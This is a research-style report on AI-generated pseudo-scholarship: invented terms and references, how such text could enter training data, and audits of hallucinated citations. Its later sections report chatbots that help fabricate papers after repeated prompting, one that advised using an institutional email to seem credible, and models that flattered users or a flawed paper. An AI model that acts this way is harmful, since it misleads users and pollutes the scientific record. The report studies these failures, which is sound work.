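# AI-generated pseudo-scholarship in training data and its effect on what language models learn

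## What pseudo-scholarship is and how text trains a model

A large language model is a program that produces text. It acquires most of its abilities from the very large collection of text that developers train it on, which includes research papers. Researchers now also use these models to write papers, some of which contain invented technical terms, invented authors, and references to articles that do not exist. These papers appear online alongside sound ones, in the same places where developers gather text to train the next model. Do models trained on these papers come to treat the invented terms as real?

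A chatbot's explanation of a fake disease does not prove that it trained on false papers. It can produce the explanation without having trained on any, and a false paper can be left out at several points before it reaches a model.

### Which papers count

Pseudo-scholarship is text in the form of research whose claims, terms, data or sources were made up by a person or program, or never checked. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, uses the term "epistemic pollution" for the closely related idea of papers, reviews and other artifacts that look like legitimate contributions to science but that nobody can rely on. Ma says they contaminate AI training data, among other things. Ma's explanation is that a plausible paper used to take expertise and a lot of time to produce, which kept many worthless papers from being written. Language models have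 reduced the work of producing a plausible paper far more than the work of checking one.

Singh (2025) recounts an episode that illustrates how little effort it now takes to produce pseudo-scholarship. Paul Ginsparg founded arXiv, the repository where researchers post papers before peer review. He and his son had no theory to publish, but they asked a chatbot on a phone how to publicize "my new theory of the universe". In under five minutes, the chatbot gave them an abstract, a complete paper with figures and references, and directions for submitting the paper to arXiv.

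A paper is not pseudo-scholarship just because its author used AI to write it. *Charting the Future of Scholarly Knowledge with AI* (Jiomekong, McGinty and colleagues, 2026) lists ways researchers now use such systems, from fixing grammar and translating to generating the whole paper. Someone who writes in a second language may run every sentence of a sound study through a model. That study can be hard to tell from one that a model wrote in full, as *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) points out, so counting machine-written papers does not show how many papers are bad.

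Singh holds that a model may clean up the prose but should not invent steps in the argument that the author cannot defend. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) treats inserting unverified references to nonexistent works as fabrication. By that strict standard, even a sound study with one such reference contains fabrication. It seems best to call only the passage with the reference "pseudo-scholarship", not the whole paper, because a model in training learns from each stretch of text, usually without any assessment of the paper it came from.

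Bad reasoning is a separate problem from invented data. In *Science or Slop?*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) use "scientific slop" for papers in which every part looks plausible but the reasoning that should connect the parts breaks down. Of the 390 AI-generated papers they studied, 143 came from FARS, a system that runs its own experiments before it writes them up, so a paper can be slop and still report real measurements. A well-argued paper can also rest on invented measurements.

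Fraud requires intent to deceive, but much pseudo-scholarship is produced without it, so Ma also includes negligent and low-effort work. A given text has the same effect on a model's training whether or not the writer meant to deceive. Intent could affect how much of this text exists, though. The open letter *The Human Guarantee* (2026), written by geoscientists, raises the concern that organisations with an economic interest in a conclusion will use AI to mass-produce misleading material until repetition looks like agreement.

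The best example so far of sound machine-written research comes from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 problems. The model had about 4,000 problems to work on, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Less than 24 hours later, the company withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). This was an honest error that somebody found by checking and then announced. Anyone who copied the collection before the withdrawal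 still has the faulty papers, with no notice attached.

About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. None of the three withdrawn papers had any, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. Few human-written papers are checked this rigorously. But the check covers only the statement in the code, so someone has to compare that with the statement in the paper. The post gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepts as a well-formed statement but that is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of it would compile. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that have Lean code, around 38 have code that does not state the paper's main result. One of those papers addresses Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since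 1960, but its code proves Corollary 5.4 instead.

Researchers can breach scholarly custom even when their results are correct. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reported that in August 2026 experts accused OpenAI of research misconduct over earlier mathematical results. But a model that trains on a correct proof does not learn a false theorem, even if the proof gives too little credit to earlier work.

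### Four kinds of invented term

New terms constantly enter the literature, and most are harmless. It helps to sort them by what supports them.

Some technical-sounding phrases have no meaning. "Vegetative electron microscopy", the subject of *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025), sounds like a laboratory technique but does not describe one.

A fabricated entity has a clear description but no instances. For example, a medical researcher in Gothenburg and her team made up bixonimania, an eye condition with no patients. They gave it symptoms (sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids) and a supposed cause, computer screens, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

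Pseudo-scholarship can also give new names to old ideas. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to search for earlier work that resembled 50 AI-generated research documents. In 24% of the documents, the experts found a method that matched existing work one to one or borrowed heavily from it without credit, and researchers behind the source papers confirmed it. One proposal, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", followed a 2023 paper step by step. It used "resonance graph" for what the paper called a "weighted adjacency matrix", the standard name for a table of the strength of the link between each pair of items. The mathematics is real, but the name is new, so a reader who searches for it will not find the earlier work.

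Such disguises are easy to produce on purpose. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, had a model reword 95 published papers into 380 proposals that looked new. They allowed at most 2% of the six-word sequences in each proposal to match the original, so a search for matching phrases would have found very little. Their own checker, which compares proposals with earlier papers claim by claim, still caught 97% of them, but it had the originals in its comparison pool.

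Finally, some coinages are legitimate. "AI slop" is also a recent term, meaning cheap machine output in high volume. Singh used it in an essay on arXiv submissions, Oh and colleagues used it a year later, and readers can look at examples of what it describes.

### A test for spurious concepts

A spurious concept is a term or entity that a model treats as established although nothing in the world or in independent research corresponds to it. Identifying one requires evidence about both the term and the model. A workable test for the term is whether anyone uses or confirms it independently of the texts that introduced it.

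To apply the test, one sets aside the earliest texts that contain the term, along with everything that cites them, copies them or comes from a model that had access to them, and looks at what is left. For a disease, there should be patients whom an independent doctor has examined. For a technique, there should be a laboratory that uses it, and for a theorem, a proof that someone else or a proof checker can check. Citations do not help because, as *The Human Guarantee* puts it, "citation does not constitute replication".

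Counting how often a term appears is quicker, and it works in some settings. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) builds a large set of nonexistent terms from pieces of real ones and discards any that occur in Dolma, an open collection of 3.4 billion documents. Zero occurrences is good evidence that a newly generated term refers to nothing real. But this test fails for the false terms in pseudo-scholarship, because once a paper has printed a term, its count is above zero.

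Whether two uses of a term are independent is partly a judgement. Two groups of authors who have never met may use the same odd phrase because they used the same paraphrasing software, and two chatbots may agree because their developers trained them on the same web pages. Even a legitimate term has no independent users on the day it appears. Oh and colleagues published their measures of "scientific slop" in October 2026, with counting rules that others can apply, and the right verdict on a term that new is "not yet" rather than "spurious". A renamed idea needs to be tested twice, once for the name and once for the idea itself. The name "resonance graph" may fail even though the matrix it refers to passes easily.

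### How a model learns from text

A model reads text as tokens. A token is usually a word or part of a word; a common word tends to be a single token, while a rare technical one usually takes several. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model works through a huge body of text (the pretraining corpus) and at each position assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, so as to raise the probability of the token that did come next. For a text of T tokens x₁, …, x_T, the quantity that training reduces is

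L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Suppose a training text contains "resonance graph", each word is one token, and the model gives "graph" a probability of 0.001 after "resonance". With natural logarithms, "graph" adds about 6.9 to the sum. If training raises the probability to 0.5, it adds only about 0.7.

Nothing in the formula refers to truth, so a sentence from a fabricated paper counts the same, token for token, as one from a careful paper. Truth affects training only indirectly, through the rest of the corpus. Thousands of texts describe real electron microscopes and largely agree with one another, so a model that has learned the facts they share predicts all of them better. An invented term from a handful of papers lacks this corroboration, but usually no other text contradicts it, since hardly anyone writes an article to deny a disease that nobody has heard of. Experiments are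 needed to find out whether a few false documents are enough to teach a model a false claim under those conditions.

A pretrained model only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant by post-training it, for instance on example answers and on ratings of its replies. This stage can teach the model to admit that it does not recognize a term, but if raters favor replies that sound helpful, it can instead teach the model to answer as though it recognizes the term.

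### Why repeating a false term is weak evidence of training

Many chatbots also use retrieval: they look up documents while they answer, often by web search, and the text they find becomes part of the input that the model continues. Retrieval does not change the model's parameters. Early in 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain put up a web page ranking technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating the page's claims, as he describes in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (BBC, 2026). No developer gathers a corpus, trains a model and releases it within a day, so the page almost certainly reached the chatbots through search.

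A model can also produce false claims by guessing. Jung and Gonen asked six widely used open models, without web search, about 62,411 invented concepts, including "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Delta Air train crash". The models answered as if a concept existed 16.2% of the time when asked directly whether it did, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. The gap was wider for Gemini 3.6 Flash, a newer commercial model from Google, which on a subset of the terms got 6.3% of the questions about existence wrong and 41.6% of those about meaning. Gemma 3, one of the six open models, placed the train crash in North Tarrytown, New York. These answers probably don't come from false papers. The question presupposes that the thing exists, the parts of the name suggest what it might be, and the model guesses the rest.

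Most of these models were not trained on Dolma, and Dolma stops in 2023, so a few of the "invented" terms may already have been in use. Jung and Gonen searched the web for a subset of the terms and found signs that 4.6% of them existed. Leaving those out did not change their findings.

They also noticed that commercial chatbots with web search often decline to explain such terms, probably because the search returns nothing. Once someone publishes even one fake paper that uses the term, the search can find it, and the chatbot can then explain the term confidently.

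When a chatbot explains a false term, the explanation may come from its training, from a page it has just looked up, or from a guess. Turning search off rules out a lookup. To separate training from guessing, researchers can ask for details that nobody could work out from the name, such as the invented discoverer or the year of the first false paper, and compare the answers with those for similar made-up terms that never appeared anywhere. A model also cannot have learned a term from a paper that came out after its developer collected the training data. Even with these checks, the evidence is circumstantial. Controlling what goes into the training and comparing the model before and after gives cleaner evidence.

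### The chain from invention to reuse

For an invented term to pass from one model's output into the parameters of another, and from there back into the literature, six things have to happen:

1. A model or a person invents the term.
2. A journal, a repository or a website publishes a text that contains it.
3. A developer, or an archive such as Common Crawl, which stores copies of web pages for anyone to use, collects the text.
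4. The text survives filtering, in which rules and trained classifiers decide which documents stay in the corpus.
5. A model learns the term from the text well enough to treat it as established.
6. Somebody reuses what the model says, in a new paper or on a new page.

A break at any one of these steps would stop the term on this route, and the evidence is much better for some steps than for others. Anyone can check a published paper for references that do not exist. Collection and filtering are harder to study because the companies with the strongest models mostly keep their corpora private, so researchers have to work from the open ones. Researchers can test learning directly, at least on models they can train themselves. For the commercial chatbots that most people use, they mostly have to infer what was learned.

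A chatbot with web search can also find a false paper the day after it appears and pass its contents to somebody writing the next one, without any model being trained on the paper. People can also copy a phrase from one another's papers without using a model. The spread of a false term through the literature is therefore good evidence that the term was invented, published and reused, but it doesn't show whether any model has the term in its parameters.

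## How language models invent terms, authors and references

A model can invent a term, an author or a reference even if it has not trained on any false papers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. One answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", from Harvard in 2005. The other two gave different titles, and none had the right title or year.

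The titles are plausible because dissertation titles in computer science follow patterns, and a model trained on many of them can predict which words go together. These patterns don't determine who wrote which dissertation, so the model also needs text about the particular person. If the corpus had little or no such text, the model still assigns probabilities to possible titles and outputs one of them.

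### Errors from error-free data

Kalai and colleagues proved that this happens even with a perfect corpus. Suppose the corpus contains only true statements. Call the set of true statements V and the set of plausible but false ones E, and write |V| and |E| for their sizes. Any model trained on the corpus can double as a classifier, which accepts a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Now test the classifier on a mixture: half true statements from the training distribution, half false ones picked at random. If it misjudges a share m of the mixture, the share of the model's own output that is false is at least

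2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their total probability in the real data. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining.

The classifier can make two kinds of error, and both imply that the model produces false statements. The classifier accepts a statement only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so a model whose classifier accepts many false statements must also produce many. If the classifier rejects many true statements, the model has put the missing probability on other statements below that threshold, and most of those are false when E is much larger than V.

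A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If the corpus doesn't include someone's birthday, the classifier does no better than chance, m is close to one half, and nearly every date the model gives is wrong. The theory also predicts that if 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear exactly once, a pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

A model that always answers "I don't know" never makes an error, but it fails at the goal of pretraining, which is to imitate the corpus. Kalai and colleagues think that hallucination survives post-training because the usual tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while declining to answer earns zero. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess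 would lose 0.8 points on average. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalizing "I don't know", since a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh all the others.

Research on models' internal workings partly explains when a model declines to answer. Ferrando (2024) and three co-authors found directions in a model's internal activity that track whether it recognizes an entity, such as an athlete or a film. By changing that activity, they could make the model refuse questions about entities it had facts on, or make up facts about ones it did not. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, Anthropic's researchers found something similar in Claude. A default circuit leads the model to decline, and recognizing a name switches that circuit off. If the name is familiar but the model has few facts about it, the circuit can switch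 off anyway, and the model invents the rest. This is a guess, but made-up terms with familiar parts might cause the same error. That would fit the confident explanations that Jung and Gonen got for terms like "entermolecule chemistry".

### How a false reference is put together

References should be easier for a model to get right than birthdays. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) found no statistical reason why pretraining should make a model invent facts that tend to appear more than once in the corpus, such as references to articles and books. But the theory only gives a minimum rate of hallucination, and real models exceed it.

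*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) measured how many repetitions a reference seems to need for a model to reproduce it correctly. Niimi asked GPT-4.1, without web search, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics, and checked all 100 references by hand. Only 15 were completely correct. Another 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no real paper.

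Accuracy rose with a paper's citation count, which Niimi uses as a proxy for how often the reference appears in the training data. He estimates that the model starts to shift from assembling references to recalling them at around 90 citations, and that recall becomes nearly word-perfect at around 1,250. As citations increase, the title and first author become accurate first. Co-authors and journal names stay mostly wrong until a paper has about 1,000 citations.

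When asked about a marketing technique called RFM analysis, the model fabricated a 2010 article, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". Some of the authors come from one real study, the opening of the title from another and the journal from a third. The rest of the title and the numbers are invented. Such mixing can happen even with heavily cited papers. The model combined a paper on generative adversarial networks that had 19,612 citations with wording from survey articles on the same subject, and gave it the subtitle "A Review and New Perspectives".

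These thresholds come from one model and about 80 real papers, so they are rough. The prompt also required five papers per topic, and although the model could leave a field blank, it could not skip a paper. Niimi found that the accuracy of the year was unrelated to citations, and suggests that the model gives a year typical of the topic. The prompt may be a simpler explanation, because it specified "recent" papers and included a template with 2023 as the sample year. All four of the faulty references that Niimi prints next to their correct versions are dated 2023.

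Published work also contains references assembled this way. Nature (2026) describes one to work by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but it listed the journal as *Nature*, where he never published the preprint, and its identifier didn't lead to the preprint.

Newer models and better tools reduce the problem. Niimi cites a study by Walters and Wilder in which 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were entirely fabricated. Research tools that fetch real papers and check each reference with ordinary code almost never invent one, according to Tay, who heads data services at a university library in Singapore and tested 100 references. The remaining errors, such as citing a real paper for a claim it does not support, are harder to spot.

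### The same few names

A request for a fictional researcher has no right answer to recall, so the output depends entirely on the model's defaults. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) measured those defaults in nine versions of Claude, ten of GPT (their appendix lists eleven) and one of Gemini. They used 30 prompts for a single expert, such as "Invent a fictional neuroscientist for a short story", and 30 for a pair. Claude and Gemini also got 30 prompts for a trio. None of the prompts supplied a name.

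The name "Elena Vasquez" appeared in 66% of the single-expert answers from Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) and 6% of those from Sonnet 4.6 (2026). The table gives the share of answers that contained each name.

| Claude version | Vasquez, single expert | Vasquez, pair | Marcus Chen, pair | Both, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 66% | 60% | 30% | 23% |
| Opus 4 (May 2025) | 30% | 37% | 27% | 20% |
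| Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 16% | 23% | 20% | 13% |
| Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 6% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | 23% | 27% | 23% | 10% |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 30% | 13% | 10% | 3% |
| Opus 4.6 (2026) | 23% | 13% | 3% | 3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 6% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 (2026) | 10% | 7% | 3% | 3% |

Each figure is based on 30 answers, so 23% and 30% differ by only two answers. The fall in the Sonnet line is too large to be such noise. But the decline across all versions isn't steady, since Opus 4.5 was back at 30% for single experts.

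Brzozowski and Chung conclude that Anthropic actively suppressed the names when it released new versions. That is possible, but the figures would look much the same if new training data had unintentionally shifted the defaults. Defaults had changed before. "Elena Rodriguez" appeared in 16% of Opus 4's single-expert answers and in none from September 2025 onward. In later Claude output, the first name "Priya" often replaces "Elena".

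They also describe the pairing of Vasquez with Marcus Chen as far above chance, but their figures support a weaker claim. Vasquez appeared in 60% of Sonnet 4's pair answers and Marcus Chen in 30%, so if the names were independent, both would appear in about 18%. Both appeared in 23%. Across all nine versions, independence predicts about 13 joint appearances, and there were 26. The stronger evidence is that Marcus Chen appeared in none of Sonnet 4's single-expert answers, so he seems to be mainly a default for the second character. A third name, Amara Okafor or Amara Okonkwo, joined them in 20% of Opus 4's trio answers but in none of Sonnet 4's.

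Gemini 2.5 Flash was more extreme, with "Aris Thorne" in 93% of its single-expert answers and "Aris Thorne" alongside "Lena Petrova" in 37% of its pair answers. The most common name in GPT was "Elara Voss", at 23% in the version that used it most. She had no regular partner, though only five GPT versions got the pair prompts. Brzozowski and Chung ran the models at a temperature of 1.0, which means each token is drawn in proportion to the model's probabilities. The concentration on one name therefore comes from those probabilities and not from a setting that always picks the likeliest token.

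A model's default name can also depend on the role. In a separate test they describe, Jochen Voss asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a software developer's name 100 times and got Marcus Chen every time. The same version never used that name in the single-expert answers they collected.

The source of the names is uncertain. Guillaume Laforge found "Dr. Thorne" 204 times in 26 book descriptions from a science fiction dataset, which might explain the surname. But he did not find "Aris Thorne" as a fixed combination, so Brzozowski and Chung suspect that something beyond frequency in the data is involved.

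All these prompts asked for fiction, so making up a person was appropriate. It becomes a problem when someone uses a model to fill in the author line of a paper. Some of the same names appear on fabricated records in Zenodo, a research repository. Real people have these names too, so a name alone isn't proof that a record is fabricated.

At least one default name has also passed from one model into others. In earlier work, Brzozowski and other colleagues studied models further trained on documents written by Claude Sonnet. By comparing probabilities in the models' output, they recovered "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" from training material in five unrelated subject areas. This is direct evidence that one model's invention can end up in another model's parameters. However, these models were deliberately trained on synthetic documents, a much more concentrated exposure than a few false papers in a web-sized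 corpus.

### New names for old methods

When language models propose a method, they also name it, whether or not the method is new. Gupta and Pruthi traced the "resonance graph", a term from a showcase of AI-written proposals, to an ordinary weighted adjacency matrix. They found a second case in "DualDiff", a paper by The AI Scientist, a system that writes complete papers. "DualDiff" has the same gating mechanism as an earlier paper on image-generating models, and its "diversity loss" closely resembles that paper's "diffusion prior loss". The AI Scientist had run up to 20 rounds of literature search but did not cite the earlier paper.

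The share of documents with confirmed copying rises from 24% to 36% if one includes cases in which Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the original researchers. The experts considered only 2 of the 50 documents completely original. They were told to assume plagiarism, which may have made them too quick to see it. In four cases, the original researchers lowered the score by two or more points on the five-point scale. The 24% already includes those corrections, but it could still be too low because the experts had limited time to search.

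Gupta and Pruthi suggest that the model may have learned to disguise existing work. It may instead be following a pattern in its training papers, where "we propose" usually precedes a new name, so a model that continues such a sentence will tend to produce one. The pipeline that generated most of the proposals could also have favored unfamiliar wording by discarding any that resembled a paper it had found, but it discarded only about 1% this way, too few to explain much.

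Gupta and Pruthi also had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 papers and then tested whether models could detect the copying. When given both the original and the copy, the models detected it about 89% of the time. When they first had to find the original through a search engine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 51% of the time and GPT-4o 69%. One disguised proposal, "Contextual Horizons", renamed "position index transformation" as "adaptive positional encoding transformation" but kept the original's numbers, including the 85% saving in computation.

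The AI-written proposals also covered a narrower range of ideas. By one measure, their titles were about three-quarters as spread out in meaning as human titles on the same topics.

### Most human coinages also disappear

Scientists often coin terms that nobody reuses. Barnett and Doubleday (2020), in *The growth of acronyms in the scientific literature*, extracted acronyms from more than 24 million titles and 18 million abstracts published between 1950 and 2019 and indexed in PubMed, a database of health and medical research. They counted any word in which at least half the characters were capitals, which includes mRNA but not N95. Of the 1.1 million different acronyms they found, about 30% occurred exactly once and another 49% between two and ten times. Only 0.2%, just over 2,000, occurred more than 10,000 times.

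They also measured how quickly other papers picked up a new acronym. Within a year, only 11% had appeared in a different paper in the same journal. Shorter acronyms were reused more often, at 17% for two characters and 8% for five or more. Limiting the search to one journal reduced the risk of counting the same letters with another meaning (ED can be an emergency department or an eating disorder), but it missed reuse elsewhere. Reuse has been slowing since the 1960s, while acronyms in abstracts rose from 0.4 per 100 words in 1956 to 4.1 in 2019.

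All of these papers predate ChatGPT, so a new acronym that appears once and never again is poor evidence that a machine wrote the paper or that the acronym stands for something made up. Most of these acronyms presumably abbreviate something real that few other people needed to mention.

Nobody seems to have made a comparable count for machine-written papers, or measured whether models coin more terms than people do or whether other researchers reuse those terms less. The closest work is on words that already existed. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) tracked 12 words that models favor, including "delve" and "pivotal", across six databases and 2.4 million full texts. Nearly half of the 2024 PubMed Central papers that used any of the 12 words used "underscore", compared with 3% to 14% in 2022. This indicates a change in style but gives no information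 about invented concepts.

### How a conversation produces a theory

In a conversation, a model's inventions can build on one another, because the text it continues includes its own earlier replies. Once it has named a user's vague idea, it can define the term, derive consequences from it and put it in a title, without anyone having to check that the term refers to anything.

In Singh's account of Ginsparg's experiment on the hiking trail, Ginsparg's son asked whether it would be a problem to submit a paper without any expertise in the field. The chatbot's response included advice to register with an institutional email address, because arXiv treats affiliation as a sign of credibility. Ginsparg told Singh that papers of this kind often have a reasonable abstract and reasonable paragraphs, and that readers find the missing steps only by trying to follow the argument. Some people write such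 papers sincerely. Ginsparg mentioned a man who spent three weeks convinced he had discovered a new branch of mathematics, after a great deal of encouragement from a chatbot.

Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* (2026) describes how Ginsparg and Alexander Alemi, an Anthropic researcher working in a personal capacity, later tested 13 models more systematically. Their requests fell into five classes, ranging from naive curiosity, such as a user with ideas about gravity asking where ordinary people could post their theories, to open fraud, such as a user wanting to submit garbage papers under a competitor's name.

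GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when the user asked only once. When the user continued with simple replies such as "can you tell me more", every model eventually helped with at least some of the requests, either by complying or by giving information that the user could act on. In one exchange, Grok-4 wrote a machine-learning paper with made-up benchmark results, labelled as fictional, though a user could easily delete such a label.

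The versions of Claude resisted best, and Grok and the early GPT models did worst. This ranking deserves some caution because Alemi works for the company that makes Claude, an assistant based on Claude designed and ran most of the test, and a language model judged the answers. Bias toward Claude is less likely to explain the effect of continued conversation, which applied to every model, including Claude. The results date from January 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

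Papers written with chatbots often contain newly coined terms. *The Narrative Adherence Exam* (Max P. B., 2026) describes a test for AI systems. Max P. B. drafted it with help from Gemini 3 Pro and submitted it to the forum LessWrong in January 2026. The abstract introduces the "NAE-15", a set of 15 modules that measures a model's "Decoupling Threshold". It also defines "Narrative Adherence" as a model's tendency to favor institutional consensus over empirical data when the two conflict. LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against work that relies on language models.

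Khaliq's *From Interpolation to Extrapolation*, which lists GPT, Grok and Claude as authors, describes invented references as "abductive extrapolation", in which a model infers what research ought to exist. It treats "hallucination" as an outdated term. This is partly right, since invented references do follow the patterns of a field. But Niimi's examples look more like scraps of real references stuck together than like theorizing, and the new name makes it easy to forget that the works don't exist.

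It is hard to tell from such texts which terms came from the person and which from the model. The next case involved a professional physicist and has a clearer record.

### A disputed criterion in physics

In late 2025 Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, wrote in the blog post *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* that he thought he had published the first research article in theoretical physics whose main idea came from an AI, GPT-5. The article is about whether making quantum mechanics nonlinear would conflict with relativity. In a nonlinear version, the law governing how a system evolves would depend on the system's state.

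*Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (Hsu, 2025) uses the Tomonaga–Schwinger formulation, which describes how a quantum state changes from one slice of spacetime to the next. Relativity allows many ways of slicing spacetime, and the physical result must not depend on the choice. Hsu derives "operator integrability conditions" that a theory must satisfy to meet this requirement, and concludes that nonlinear changes to quantum mechanics violate them.

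Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, objects in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the conditions test the wrong property. He says they test whether the Hamiltonian, the part of the theory that generates change over time, is local, meaning that what happens at a point depends only on conditions there. A nonlinear theory can therefore pass if it is local, while a nonlocal theory fails even if it is linear. Oppenheim adds that Nicolas Gisin and Joe Polchinski identified the correct criterion 35 years ago. Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, also rejects the article's central claim and argues that the Tomonaga–Schwinger equation stays compatible with relativity after the nonlinear change.

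Replying in the comments under Oppenheim's essay *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), Hsu pointed out that a recent nonlinear model by Kaplan and Rajendran, which they believe escapes the Gisin–Polchinski result, fails the new conditions. He suggested that the conditions may be more powerful than Oppenheim thinks, and defended re-examining the question with the tools of quantum field theory. In *AI's First Physics Paper*, Kajuri agrees that ruling out models like this one is a valid unsolved problem. But the failure of one model doesn't answer Oppenheim's objection, because a theory that is both nonlinear and nonlocal would fail because it is nonlocal. To answer the objection, Hsu would need to show that a local nonlinear theory also fails the conditions.

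Hsu stands behind his article's argument and had it checked, so the article isn't pseudo-scholarship in the sense used here. According to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*, he has one model propose an idea and a second verify it. He compares AI to a "brilliant but unreliable genius" whose mistakes even experts can miss.

Oppenheim ran a similar check. Gemini 3.0 praised the article as a breakthrough, then reversed its assessment when he pointed out the earlier work. GPT-5.1 did better and noted that the article contributed nothing new. None of the models he tried identified the mismatch between the criterion and the theories it was supposed to test.

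## How much fabricated material has entered the research literature

Invented references are the easiest of a model's fabrications to count, because a cited work either exists or doesn't. Nobody seems to have counted invented terms or data on a comparable scale, so most of the evidence about fabrication in the literature comes from reference lists.

### An audit of 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, the broadest count so far. The team includes Paul Ginsparg, arXiv's founder. They worked in five steps:

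1. They extracted each reference and picked out the title.
2. They searched for the title in an index of two large databases of scholarly works, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of the references.
3. They had GPT-4o-mini discard entries that were probably not academic works, which left 2.33% unmatched. Then they repaired badly extracted titles and searched again, which left 1.54%.
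4. They looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if Google Scholar had a matching record or showed that several papers cited a work with that title.
5. From the share still unmatched, they subtracted the share that had gone unmatched before language models came into wide use.

The subtraction is necessary because databases miss some real works and software sometimes garbles a title, so a small share of references went unmatched even in 2020. That share held fairly steady through late 2022 and rose sharply in 2023. The steepest growth began in mid-2024, about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects newer tools that search for literature and write the citations themselves. The table shows how far the August 2025 rate exceeded the earlier rate.

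| Collection | Papers | References | Excess unmatched | Estimated hallucinated citations that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science, law, humanities) | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (journal articles, 10% sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

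The estimate for 2025 is 146,932 hallucinated citations, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year. Almost two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the count was evidently scaled up from the sample. The SSRN count may be too low because that month's records may be incomplete. A rate of 1.91% and a count of 767 imply only about 40,000 references that month, roughly a tenth of what the total of 26.8 million would suggest.

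The method estimates how many hallucinated references a large collection contains, but it cannot show whether a particular reference is hallucinated. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 0.6% of references went unmatched before 2023 and 1.0% do now. The excess is 0.4 percentage points, so about two in five of today's unmatched references are probably hallucinated, and the other three would have gone unmatched anyway. Both kinds look the same when a title goes unmatched, so somebody has to search for the work by hand before accusing an author.

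The estimate could be too low or too high. It counts only references with invented titles, so it misses real titles listed with the wrong authors. The fourth step also accepts a false title as real once several papers have repeated it, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and exist only because papers cite them. The estimate could be too high because the subtraction assumes that the rate of ordinary errors has stayed the same. If researchers now cite more works that databases are slow to add, such as very recent preprints, some of the excess isn't hallucination. The arXiv subfields with more signs of AI writing in their abstracts also have higher excess rates (a correlation of 0.44). This supports attributing the excess to language models, although a fast-moving field could have both more AI writing and more citations to very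 recent work.

In a second audit, published in *The Lancet*, Topaz and colleagues applied a stricter test to biomedical papers and found far fewer fabricated references. They checked 97.1 million references that had an identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent code linking to a publication). They counted a reference as fabricated only if the identifier's record did not match it and no major database had the title. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares the two studies.

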